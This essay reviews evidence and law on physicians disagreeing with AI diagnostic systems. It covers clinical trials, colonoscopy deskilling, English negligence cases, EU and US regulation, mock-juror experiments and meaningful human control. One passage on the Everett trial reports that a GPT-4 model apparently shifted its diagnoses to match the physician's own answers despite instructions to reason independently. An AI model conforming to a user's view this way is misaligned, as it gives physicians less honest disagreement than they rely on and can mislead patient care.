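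*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on a language model in live use at 15 clinics in Nairobi run by Penda Health. Most clinicians there are clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete a supervised internship. The tool, AI Consult, checks the record as the clinician fills it in. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell that the clinician may ignore, or a red alert that she must acknowledge before she continues. She can keep her decision even after a red alert.

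Across 39,849 visits, physicians who reviewed the records found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. These clinicians must have changed their minds or worked more carefully often enough to reduce errors. Of their patients, 3.8 percent later reported not feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent of patients whose clinicians did not have the tool, a difference that could be due to chance. Several of the researchers work at OpenAI, whose GPT-4o model the tool used, but the reviewing physicians were independent.

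An earlier version of the tool had worked less well. It gave feedback only when a clinician clicked a button, and clinicians used it in only about 60 percent of visits. An internal audit also found many cases in which they had not followed correct and useful advice. The later version gave feedback unasked, at the moment of decision, and interrupted clinicians only for serious problems. How much physicians defer to a system that contradicts them therefore seems to depend partly on how it presents its advice.

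### Cases without a known answer

Nearly all of these studies judge diagnoses against a reference that the researchers trust, so they can show how physicians respond to a system's errors and to their own. Faultless disagreements, in which neither the physician nor the system has made a mistake, have no such reference. Few researchers have recorded how often physicians defer to the system in these cases and why, although they could do so without a reference.

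Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, come closer with a study of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Some treatments work better than others on average, but a physician often cannot know which is best for a particular patient. For example, more fluid may raise dangerously low blood pressure, but it may also build up in the lungs. The researchers showed 25 physicians complex real cases with several kinds of AI-generated information, such as unusual features of the case, what other clinicians had done for similar patients, or a recommended plan. The physicians reasoned aloud while deciding.

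The physicians used the information to resolve contradictions in the case, to consider alternatives, or to settle on a plan they were already inclined towards. Counting only acceptances and rejections would miss most of this, such as a physician keeping her plan but ordering another test because the system's recommendation conflicted with it. The study was small, concerned treatment rather than diagnosis, and did not measure whether the decisions were good. Kempt and colleagues fear that a system will reduce the physician's role to confirming or denying, but the study suggests that this need not happen.

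### Whether physicians let the machine go first

The most direct test of the second prediction is a randomised trial by Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. They gave 70 American physicians up to six written cases and a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its reasoning with theirs. One group saw the model's analysis before giving their own, while the other answered first and could revise their answers after seeing it.

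Physicians who saw the model's analysis before answering scored 85 percent. Those who answered first scored 75 percent, then 82 percent after seeing the model's analysis. The difference between 85 and 82 percent could easily be chance. But seeing the analysis first may have helped with the final diagnosis and next steps, where those physicians scored 8.9 points higher than the other group.

The physicians also did not seem to copy the model. Everett and colleagues examined 29 cases in which the model went first, and all three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the model's list in only one. When the physician went first and the model was given her answers, all three appeared in 48 percent of cases. The model was probably adjusting to her answers, although it was instructed to reason independently. A physician who tells a language model her diagnosis before asking for a second opinion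 may therefore get less disagreement than she should.

The trial's findings may not apply to other models or working conditions. The model scored nearly 90 percent on its own, and the researchers had reminded the physicians that it could be wrong and encouraged them to challenge it. A tired physician with a full waiting room might use the same model differently. The radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study, who saw a suggestion from the start and received no such warning, followed bad advice much more often.

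Evidence from real consultations suggests that physicians do not simply copy a system's assessment, but it is hard to interpret. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which some physicians worked with a chatbot's assessment of the patient. If they had copied it, their notes should have differed from those of physicians without it, but a classifier could not reliably tell the two sets apart. There was also no significant difference in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. The physicians may have thought for themselves, but they may also have ignored the chatbot or reached the same conclusions as it did.

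If physicians came to rely on diagnostic systems, they might eventually lose the skill to contradict them. The evidence comes mostly from colonoscopy, where AI systems mark possible polyps on the screen. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, Budzyń and colleagues found that experienced endoscopists working without AI detected precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of examinations before their clinics introduced such a system and 22.4 percent afterward.

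Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, did not find this loss in a prospective Norwegian trial of 5,013 colonoscopies. Inexperienced endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 31.9 percent of examinations before they had the system, 39.5 percent while they used it and 36.3 percent after the researchers removed it. The figures for experienced endoscopists were 28.3, 26.7 and 27.2 percent. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's final rate differed significantly from its initial rate.

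Pedersen and colleagues point out that Budzyń's endoscopists were still using AI for some patients when they performed the unaided examinations. The loss may therefore be a temporary habit that fades once the system is removed, which would not help a hospital that plans to keep its system. The Norwegian trial had only 13 endoscopists, some of whom did few examinations in the last phase, so it could have missed a modest loss. Spotting polyps is also a narrower skill than diagnosis.

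The second prediction therefore seems about half right. Physicians often adopt a system's wrong answer, especially if they are inexperienced or in a hurry. But no study shows that they do so to avoid disagreement, which is the motive Kempt and colleagues suppose, and seeing the system's answer first does not by itself stop them from thinking.

### Whether physicians grow reluctant

There is much less evidence about the first prediction, because a physician's reluctance to voice a suspicion leaves no recorded disagreement to count. The Seoul study could not detect this reluctance because the clinicians gave their first diagnoses three months before the system could contradict them.

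Everett and colleagues' trial happens to provide a rough test of whether the prospect of contradiction inhibits physicians. The physicians who answered first knew that a model would comment on their answers, and they got credit for each plausible diagnosis they listed, so holding back would have lowered their scores. They scored 75 percent, while physicians who used only conventional resources in an earlier study with the same cases and scoring scored a median of 74 percent. This suggests that the prospect of contradiction did not inhibit them. But the two studies tested different physicians in different years, and nobody was going to hold a wrong answer against the physicians in the trial. Kempt and colleagues think physicians would be cautious because a wrong answer could be held against them.

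Physicians' own accounts are mixed. In *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy*, a small set of trial interviews, most participants did not fear losing their clinical autonomy, though some risks they raised, such as automation bias and loss of skill, could gradually reduce it. At the 2026 European Congress of Radiology, some radiologists worried that a recorded disagreement with AI could be used against them, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *ECR*. Researchers have since tested that fear on mock jurors. However, a physician who is reluctant to record a disagreement can still diagnose as she thinks best.

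One result from Nairobi could be a mild form of what Kempt and colleagues describe. Among clinicians with AI Consult, the share of visits that initially triggered a red alert fell from 45 to 35 percent during the study. Korom and colleagues conclude that clinicians had learned to avoid the problems that cause alerts, and the lower error rates support this conclusion. But clinicians could also have learned to write whatever prevented alerts. Distinguishing the two explanations would require looking at cases where the clinician was right and the tool was wrong, which the overall alert rate does not separate out.

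For rare diseases, the nearest evidence is Spitzer and colleagues' finding about lists. If a list of five diagnoses makes a radiologist less likely to think of a sixth, a rare disease that the system leaves out may never occur to her. The patient would be no better off than if she had thought of the disease and suppressed the thought, but failing to think of it calls for a different remedy from fear of contradiction. A system that listed the rare disease would make her more likely to consider it.

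So the first prediction remains plausible but unsupported. A proper test would give physicians cases of a rare disease that the system mistakes for a common one. One group would work alone, a second would know that the system would judge each case after them, and a third would also know that a supervisor would see any disagreement. If Kempt and colleagues are right, the rare disease should appear less often in the second group's lists than in the first's, and least often in the third's.

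## Disagreement in negligence law and before jurors

A radiologist rejects a system's flag and sends her patient home, but the flag turns out to have been right. To win a negligence claim in England, the patient has to prove a breach of duty that caused harm, and a wrong diagnosis is not in itself a breach. The court has to decide whether the radiologist acted reasonably on what she knew at the time, including that the system disagreed with her.

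### The Bolam and Bolitho tests

English courts judge a physician's conduct by the standards of other physicians, a rule that comes from Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee (1957). A hospital gave a patient electroconvulsive therapy without relaxant drugs or physical restraint, and he was severely injured. Doctors at the time disagreed about both precautions. The hospital was not negligent, because a responsible body of medical opinion accepted what it had done. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, confirmed the rule in Maynard v West Midlands Regional Health Authority, holding that a judge may not find negligence merely because he prefers one respectable body of opinion to another.

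Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority (1997) limited this. The body of opinion must have a logical basis, which includes the experts having weighed the risks of a practice against its benefits. In that case, a child died after doctors did not insert a breathing tube, and the court accepted that a competent doctor could have decided against inserting one. Berz, whose article reviews these cases, also cites Marriott v West Midlands Health Authority (1999), which shows that courts may find it indefensible not to refer a patient for tests even when serious harm was unlikely.

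The Bolam test suits faultless disagreements well, since it protects a physician whose conclusion some competent colleagues would share and others would not. But once a system has flagged an image, the test protects a radiologist only if responsible colleagues would both have read the image as normal and have sent the patient home knowing about the flag. Most would presumably look at the flagged area again first, so a radiologist who did not might struggle to find experts to defend her.

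The experts would also have to defend the level of risk. In the screening example used earlier, about 2 percent of the women whose flags the physician rejected had cancer. A responsible body of radiologists could probably justify not doing a biopsy at 2 percent, but after Bolitho they could not rely on customary practice alone.

Not telling the patient about the flag could be a separate breach. Since Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board (2015), physicians must tell patients about any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would consider significant. Courts have held that a surgeon had to disclose a 1 to 2 percent risk of paralysis, and a 2 percent chance of cancer looks comparable. But the duty concerns the risks of a proposed treatment, and a court might not want to extend it to every suspicion a physician has considered and rejected.

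A patient who proves a breach can still lose on causation. Suppose the radiologist should have ordered a biopsy, but the cancer was so aggressive that finding it a year earlier would have saved only 40 percent of such patients. If the patient dies, her family cannot show that the delay probably killed her. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) adds that a patient who says her physician should have used AI, or used it properly, must show what would probably have happened if the physician had done so, even though it may be impossible to reproduce the AI's output. Lockfisch and colleagues found that equally accurate copies of one network sometimes gave different answers about the same image, which suggests that this worry is realistic.

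### Whether a system's output could work like a guideline

Patients often find negligence hard to prove because the hospital knows much more about what happened than they do. Courts once shifted the legal burden of proof to the hospital in some cases for this reason, but the House of Lords curtailed this in 1988. According to Berz, judges increasingly rely on clinical guidelines, such as those from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which evaluates treatments and technologies for the NHS. A physician who followed a guideline normally has strong evidence that she acted reasonably. The High Court held in Price v Cwm Taf University Health Board (2019) that a physician who departed from a guideline has to explain why. If she doesn't, the court may infer that she was negligent.

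If a court treated a system's output like a clinical guideline, an unexplained rejection would be evidence against the physician. There are good reasons to be cautious about this comparison. A guideline carries weight because experts have reviewed the evidence and published their reasoning, and physicians can read it before they meet the patient. A flag on a mammogram concerns one image, usually comes without reasons, and might disappear with the next version of the software.

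Berz proposes looking at who has endorsed the tool. If NICE recommends a system for a certain purpose, that recommendation is evidence of what responsible physicians do. When the system then gives a high-confidence result when used for that purpose, a reasonable physician may have to consider it. She should have a clinical reason for rejecting it, although rejecting it is not negligent in itself.

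This seems right, but the inference should be modest. Nearly all the rejections in the screening example were correct, so a rejection alone is weak evidence of carelessness. A log showing that she closed the alert after two seconds would be much stronger evidence, as would a file with no sign that she had looked at the area again.

### Why greater accuracy alone creates no duty to defer

Berz argues that a physician does not breach her duty simply by declining to follow a system that is more accurate than the average physician. Berz relies partly on the poor results of some systems in hospital tests, an objection that better systems could overcome. Her other arguments would apply even to a very good system.

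One argument is that a system that beats the average physician may not beat a particular physician with a particular patient. A court would need to know that the system's superiority was decisive in the case before it, and published accuracy figures rarely show that. The point about patients is convincing, as the track-record calculations showed. The point about physicians is hard to reconcile with the objective standard of care, under which a weak radiologist can hardly defend herself by saying that nobody compared the system with her personally. The argument mainly helps an unusually good radiologist, who may have reason to trust herself over a system that beats her colleagues.

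Berz also notes that judges are reluctant to decide individual cases on population statistics. In XYZ v Schering Health Care (2002), women claimed that oral contraceptives had caused their cardiovascular injuries, and the court considered whether a doubling of the risk could prove causation. If 10 in 100,000 women suffer such an injury without the pill and 25 do with it, then 15 of the 25 injuries are due to the pill, so the pill is more likely than not to have caused any one of the 25. At exactly double the risk, the probability is 50%. Berz adds that this reasoning needs sound and complete data, and that English judges have remained wary of it.

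But Schering concerned the cause of a past injury. A radiologist deciding on a biopsy faces an uncertain future and, like every physician, has to use probabilities drawn from other patients. Judges can doubt that statistics prove causation and still expect physicians to consider them.

A further argument concerns the economic analysis of negligence. According to a formula by the American judge Learned Hand, a person is negligent if she omits a precaution whose burden *B* is smaller than the probability of harm *P* multiplied by the size of the loss *L*:

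*B* < *P* × *L*

English courts weigh the same considerations but do not apply the formula as a rule. If a biopsy is one-twentieth as bad as a missed cancer, it is worthwhile once the probability of cancer exceeds 5 percent. Berz objects that nobody can estimate *P* for a particular patient without access to an opaque system's data, design and calibration. This seems too pessimistic, because a hospital that records what happened to flagged patients can estimate how often flags are right without knowing how the system produces them. Her objection still holds where no such record exists.

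Her most persuasive argument is about fairness. If a system does worse for a small group, such as patients with a rare condition or an ethnic minority that rarely appears in the training data, a legal duty to follow it would worsen these patients' care in order to improve everyone else's.

### Berz's two stages of transparency

Berz thinks a duty to use or follow a system can arise, depending on information that physicians should get at two times. "Pre-deployment transparency" requires the developer to disclose what the system is for, where its data came from and how well it performs before a hospital adopts it. "Post-deployment interpretability" requires that the physician be able to understand in clinical terms why the system made a particular recommendation for a particular patient, though she need not understand the whole algorithm.

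Berz would expect physicians to use a system if regulators have approved it, a body such as NICE has endorsed it, and the developer has disclosed enough about it. A physician who did not would have to explain why, for example that the patient had refused or fell outside the group the system was built for. Unease about AI alone would not be a good enough reason. She would have a duty to follow a particular recommendation only if the system also suited the patient and she could interpret its output. Otherwise she would keep her discretion, and Berz thinks she should not be liable if she exercises it reasonably and openly.

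To illustrate interpretability, Berz imagines a screen that shows "malignancy risk: 0.72" along with which features of the patient produced the figure, how uncertain it is, and whether the patient differs from those in the training data. A warning that the patient differs would give a physician a concrete reason to disagree with the system.

The requirement is open to two objections. First, it could excuse a physician from following a system based on radiomics, whose measurements she cannot check by eye, even if good trials had shown that the system saves lives. Patients might reasonably prefer a physician who followed it. Second, a tool can meet the requirement without explaining much. Berz counts coloured overlays like the one described earlier as useful, but a court that treated an overlay as sufficient would be imposing a duty on a physician who understood very little about the tool's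 result.

Other lawyers go further than Berz towards a duty to use AI. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a statement on how English law applies to harm from AI. Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim* reports one of its examples, in which a radiologist fails to use a system that is extremely effective at finding tumours and available at a reasonable cost. She could be liable if a competent radiologist would have used it. The statement is not law, but Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* notes that English judges have adopted the Taskforce's earlier statements on other technologies.

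The two positions are probably closer than they look. Clyde & Co thinks the Bolam test would still decide the radiologist's case, so she would have a defence if responsible colleagues also worked without the system for a logical reason. NICE's endorsement would make such colleagues harder to find. A radiologist who considers a system's flag and rejects it has still used the system.

### Being wrong together with the system

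A physician can also face legal trouble for agreeing with a system. Berz imagines a system for the early detection of brain tumours that fails to flag one. The physician relies on this result and orders no further tests, and the harm is irreversible by the time anyone finds the tumour.

Berz thinks the physician would appear, at first sight, to have acted reasonably if NICE had recommended the system. She would lose that protection if she had used the system outside its intended purpose or on a kind of patient for whom it had not been validated. She could also lose it if the highlighted regions of the scan did not fit the system's conclusion and she did not investigate. When a patient's life is at stake, she may have a duty to do conventional tests simply because there is no visible reason for the output. If those tests confirm the output, relying on it is normally reasonable, however opaque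 the system is.

Every system will sometimes fail, and the law does not require a hospital to give up a useful one for that reason. Berz compares the situation to Bolton v Stone (1951), in which a cricket club did not have to stop playing after a ball hit a woman outside the ground, because such accidents were very rare.

A patient can suffer serious harm from a false output even if nobody treating her was negligent. Her remaining option is to sue the developer, which is difficult in Britain. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers liable for defective products, but according to Mondaq's *Doctors bots and the buck*, courts have held that software is not a "product" under the Act. Clyde & Co suggests that the Act might cover a scanner with built-in AI but not a chatbot. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, plans to review the definition.

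Most claims will probably be against the hospital instead. An NHS trust, the public body that runs hospitals, owes its patients a duty it cannot delegate, so it is unlikely to escape liability by blaming a defective system. It is also liable for its employees' negligence. The trust can try to recover the money from the developer, especially if its contract provides for that. eWeek's *UK Doctors Could Face Claims Over NHS AI Errors* reports a warning from the Medical Protection Society, which supports doctors facing claims, that doctors should not automatically bear liability for tools that others developed or supplied.

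### Records and missing evidence

If a disagreement leads to a legal dispute, both sides will want to know what the system showed, which version was running, and what the physician did next. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS, issued guidance in September 2026 advising hospitals to document all of this, along with the reasons for following or overriding a recommendation. The law firm Clyde & Co advises physicians who consult a chatbot to record the prompt, why they used the tool, and why they agreed with its answer. Physicians therefore need to document agreement as well as disagreement, and Jongsma and Sand make a similar argument on ethical grounds.

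A patient may be unable to show what went wrong inside an opaque system. Lawyers sometimes rely on the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur*, "the thing speaks for itself", which lets a court infer negligence from an accident that would not normally happen with proper care. Berz thinks it will seldom help here, because even validated systems produce false results and developers, hospitals and physicians share control over a system.

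Berz puts more hope in adverse inferences. In Keefe v The Isle of Man Steam Packet Company (2010), an employer had not taken the noise measurements required by law. The court judged the employee's evidence about the noise more favourably and the employer's more sceptically, but it did not reverse the burden of proof. In Shawe-Lincoln v Neelakandan (2012), the judge refused to draw the inference the patient wanted from a missing call log because nobody had a duty to keep it. Berz concludes that a court can hold missing AI records against a hospital if the hospital had a duty to keep them and that duty was meant to protect this kind of evidence.

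The inference would cover what the hospital failed to preserve, such as the system's output or the physician's response. It is less clear that it could cover information nobody could have recorded, such as why a neural network associates a texture with cancer. Berz thinks courts may still adjust what they expect a patient to prove if the use of an opaque system contributed to the gap in the evidence.

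The EU AI Act requires hospitals to keep the automatic logs of high-risk systems for at least six months. If a missed cancer is discovered a year after the mammogram, a hospital that kept its logs only for the minimum period would already have deleted the evidence about the AI's flag, though a note in the patient's file would remain.

### Rules on oversight and liability at the end of 2026

Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, which include much diagnostic software, for human oversight. Users must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or override its output. The article does not specify when a physician should disagree with an output or who is liable if she is wrong.

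As adopted in 2024, the Act was to apply these duties to AI in medical devices from August 2027, a year later than for most other high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date to August 2028 at the latest.

The new EU Product Liability Directive applies sooner, to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, so a patient can claim compensation from the manufacturer of a defective diagnostic system without proving that anyone was careless. If technical complexity makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it. But a single false result will not necessarily show that a system is defective, since even good systems produce some.

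The Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove fault in claims involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025. National law therefore still largely determines whether a European physician was negligent in rejecting a system's flag. The draft directive treated cases in which a person acts on a system's advice as raising no special difficulties. Berz disagrees, because physicians cannot easily question advice that rests on hidden correlations.

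In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that the physician can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she need not rely primarily on the software. Another excludes software that analyses medical images, so the radiologist's mammogram system would not qualify. The Food and Drug Administration revised its guidance on the exemption in January 2026, but both conditions are in the statute. They determine which products need the agency's clearance, while state courts decide malpractice claims.

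These courts and those in England have said little so far. NHS Resolution writes that case law has not yet clarified the standard of care for treatment involving AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a September 2026 opinion article by Sokol, which reports that NHS Resolution has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. No reported judgment appears to have settled who was negligent when a physician and a diagnostic system disagreed. Members of Britain's National AI Commission, which advises on regulating AI in healthcare, agreed that unclear liability was a significant obstacle to its adoption.

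### Mock jurors and the missed abnormality

Without real judgments, researchers have turned to invented lawsuits. Bernstein and colleagues published the best-known experiment in the journal NEJM AI in 2025. They asked 1,334 American adults to judge a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed (652 participants) or a cancer (682). Participants read one of five versions of the case and decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share who sided with the patient:

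| What participants read about AI | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed the abnormality | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of its negative results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, and 50% of its positive results are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. Yet in the brain bleed case, the share of jurors siding with the patient was almost 17 percentage points higher when the radiologist rejected a correct AI flag than when she used no AI. When the AI also missed the bleed, the share was not significantly lower than with no AI. Disagreeing with the AI therefore seems to increase a radiologist's legal risk more than agreeing with it reduces that risk.

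A radiologist who has seen a flag knows more than one who has not, so participants could reasonably have expected more of her without being biased against her. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, Bernstein suggests another explanation, that people often think of AI as magic that gets everything right.

Telling participants about the system's errors removed the penalty in the brain bleed case. The effect was much smaller in the cancer case and, with roughly 135 people in each group, could easily be due to chance.

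Participants may not have used the error rates well. Even if half of a system's positive results are wrong, a flag still means a 50 percent chance of a brain bleed, which is a strong reason to take it seriously. The researchers suspect that just thinking of the machine as imperfect made participants more forgiving of an imperfect radiologist.

A record of the flags this radiologist had rejected would be more useful to jurors than the system's general error rate. In the screening example, about 92 percent of all the system's flags were false, compared with 98 percent of the rejected ones, so the record would give her a stronger defence.

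### Reading the scan before seeing the flag

The same group then tested whether the radiologist's workflow matters. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read about a 50-year-old who came to an emergency department with sudden neurological symptoms. The AI system correctly flagged the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient received a clot-dissolving drug and then suffered irreversible brain damage.

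In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's flag. In the other, she read it first without the AI and then again with it. Nearly 75 percent of participants (106 of 142) found a breach of duty when she read the scan once, compared with 53 percent (74 of 140) when she read it twice.

Two readings may look more careful, or participants may have been impressed that the radiologist had formed an independent opinion before she saw the flag. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because both features changed together. Separating them would require a third version in which she reads the scan twice but sees the flag both times. AJMC (2026) adds that nobody knows whether a double reading would also help a radiologist when the AI misses the abnormality.

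### Accepting and rejecting advice about treatment

The earliest of these experiments, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), tested legal scholars' warning that physicians who followed unusual AI advice would risk liability because courts favour standard care. The sample was 2,000 American adults, of whom 1,356 remained in the analysis. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug for ovarian cancer or five times as much. The physician accepted or rejected the advice, and either decision harmed the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

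In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with American and German laypeople and with 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts appoint medical experts, whose opinion often decides the case. Most of the data are from 2023.

| AI's advice and physician's response | US laypeople, 2020 | US laypeople, 2023 | German laypeople | German physicians |
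|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | about 6 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

All four groups judged a physician more harshly for rejecting advice to give the standard dose than for accepting it. When the advice was unusual, they did not clearly judge a physician less harshly for rejecting it and giving the standard dose. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that people give weight to both standard care and the AI's advice.

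This conclusion also omits that, in the American results, the penalty for rejecting standard advice fell from 1.9 points in 2020 to 0.7 in 2023. Different samples may explain part of the fall, but it still matters to physicians who fear that disagreement will become increasingly risky. The conclusion is less secure for the German physicians. Their ratings depended on whether the physician had accepted the advice, but the interaction between acceptance and type of advice, which the researchers' explanation predicts, was not statistically significant, possibly because the sample was too small.

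### What invented lawsuits leave out

Participants in these studies read a short text and answered alone, whereas real jurors hear experts from both sides and deliberate together. Most malpractice claims also settle before reaching a jury. Tobia and colleagues acknowledge that expert testimony might change the outcome, for example if jurors tend to believe the expert who favours the AI. In England, a judge decides such cases without a jury, so laypeople's opinions matter there only indirectly.

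Participants also knew from the start that the radiologist's patient had suffered brain damage, and this hindsight could count against her even if she had good reasons for rejecting a flag. Hindsight affects real trials as well. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that once someone has pointed out an abnormality to jurors, it is hard to convince them that a trained radiologist could excusably miss it. A saved image with the system's mark around the tumour would make the abnormality very clear to jurors.

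None of the radiology experiments included a patient harmed by a false alarm, such as a healthy woman who suffers complications from a biopsy that her radiologist thought unnecessary but ordered because of a flag. Radiologists who worry only about missing a cancer have an incentive to accept flags they disagree with. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that the consequences of disagreeing with AI have become too severe, and that patients face extra tests and anxiety as a result. In the screening example, a physician who accepted every flag she would otherwise have rejected would catch 18 more cancers among 10,000 women, but would also call back 792 healthy women.

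## The conditions of a meaningful disagreement

Mock jurors harshly judged a radiologist who rejected a correct flag. Kempt and colleagues want physicians to be able to disagree with a system without being blamed every time they are wrong, because they think physicians can fully use their expertise only with that protection. But they do not want to protect every rejection. Their framework, based on an idea from a debate about weapons, identifies the disagreements that a physician can handle responsibly, which they call meaningful.

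### Human control over weapons

*Killer Robots* (2013), by Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns for legal limits on weapons, was an early call for "meaningful human control". The British government had promised parliament that humans would always control the operation of weapons. But in a 2011 paper, the Ministry of Defence described it as only a small technical step to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors, and thought this could be legal. Article 36 replied that the promise needed a definition of control, because a human sets some parameters of even a fully autonomous weapon's mission, so on a loose definition humans control every weapon.

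Article 36 set out three requirements for "meaningful human control" over each individual attack. The people responsible for the attack need enough information about the target area, the weapon's effects and why a particular object was selected as a target. A human must start the attack by a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) notes that others adopted the phrase without that detail, so it could refer to single attacks, whole weapon systems or only their critical functions.

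The phrase is just as ambiguous in medicine, where people can control which system is chosen, how physicians use it, or a single diagnosis. Kempt and colleagues are concerned with the single diagnosis, the closest medical counterpart to the individual attacks Article 36 discusses.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, gave the first detailed philosophical account of the idea. They argue that a human's presence is not enough, since someone who presses a button by reflex when a light comes on controls very little. They build on the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that people are responsible for an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone under the influence of a powerful drug fails the first test, and someone who has been brainwashed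 fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn these tests into conditions for machines.

The first condition is *tracking*. A decision-making system, which here includes the people as well as the software, must respond to the relevant facts and to the relevant moral reasons of humans. They base their account of responding to facts on the philosopher Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. A system tracks cancer if, across a wide range of circumstances, it would report cancer when a woman has it and would not report it when she doesn't. A good score is therefore not enough. They describe a program that told photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies without error, but did so by detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. The system described earlier that learned to associate a scanner's mark with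 cancer fails in the same way.

Responding to reasons is a separate condition. If a patient is so frail that a biopsy would be dangerous, her frailty is a reason against the biopsy, and the decision should change accordingly. Software with a fixed threshold may not account for her frailty, but a radiologist can, so the two together can respond to reasons even if the software alone cannot.

The second condition is *tracing*. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be in a position to understand both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. In a military example, the programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The condition is not met because no one person has both kinds of understanding. A hospital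 could easily end up in the same situation, with developers who know that their system performs poorly on women with breast implants and radiologists who know only that they have to sign the report.

Tracing also gives users and designers duties before anything goes wrong. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare users of autonomous systems to pilots, who should check before a flight whether the aircraft's automatic systems will let them do what they ought to do. Designers must not make such checks unduly difficult. If users and designers fulfill these duties well, humans may keep control of a system without approving each action shortly before it happens.

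### The concept in health care

Medical ethicists use the phrase "meaningful human control" more often than they apply the concept behind it. Hille, Hummel and Braun (2023), in *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?*, reviewed 42 publications from 2016 to 2021 that used the phrase in connection with health. Of these, 28 used it in only one or two paragraphs. Only eight mentioned tracking and tracing, and most passages did not specify who should exercise control, when, or for what purpose. Hille and colleagues conclude that health care does not yet have a robust version of the concept.

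They suspect that medicine is partly the cause, because it involves more people than a weapon's chain of command and because patients differ in how much control they want and over what. They also warn of a "labelling gap", in which a hospital treats the label "under meaningful human control" as proof that using a system is justified. A system could deserve the label and still be wrong for a certain group of patients.

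The review's search ended in September 2021, a few months before Kempt and colleagues published their framework. Later proposals have been more specific. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues, 2026) derives five requirements from the idea that medicine is a moral commitment to the patient: clinical judgement must come first, clinicians must not be forced to automate, systems must be traceable and explainable, patients must know about their use, and clinicians must keep their authority. Like Kempt and colleagues' framework, these requirements do more to protect the clinician's position than to test the system.

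### What the framework borrows and leaves out

Kempt and colleagues say that the concept of meaningful human control inspired their approach. From it they take the practice of classifying systems by how much control humans keep, the worry that a human's role could shrink to confirming or denying, and the principle that a human remains responsible.

Their framework leaves out tracking and tracing. It requires a system's diagnosis to be reasonable but includes no test of whether the system responds to the disease or to something irrelevant, such as snow. It also focuses on one physician and one diagnosis, and hardly mentions the developers and the hospital, who matter a great deal for tracing.

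Meaningful disagreement and meaningful human control can therefore each exist without the other. Suppose a hospital has tested an opaque system thoroughly, restricts it to suitable patients, and has trained its radiologists in its limits. The system may well satisfy both tracking and tracing, but a radiologist who cannot tell how it arrived at a flag cannot disagree with it meaningfully. Now suppose another system relies on the scanner's mark but produces persuasive written explanations. A physician might find its diagnosis intelligible and argue with it at length, even though the system does not track cancer.

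### The five conditions

Kempt and colleagues' argument contains five conditions, though they do not number them. The first three determine whether a disagreement is meaningful, and the other two govern what the physician may do about it.

1. **Both positions are reasonable.** Kempt and colleagues take this from the philosophy of disagreement between people, where each side has to accept that the other's view is reasonable. If one diagnosis is plainly unreasonable, there is nothing to weigh and the physician should set it aside. A system should therefore meet a baseline of reasonableness before its output can compete with a physician's diagnosis.

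2. **The physician accepts her own limits.** Someone who thinks she cannot be wrong will treat every contrary result as a malfunction. The physician in the early-cancer case meets this condition, because she is not certain enough to reject the system's result outright.

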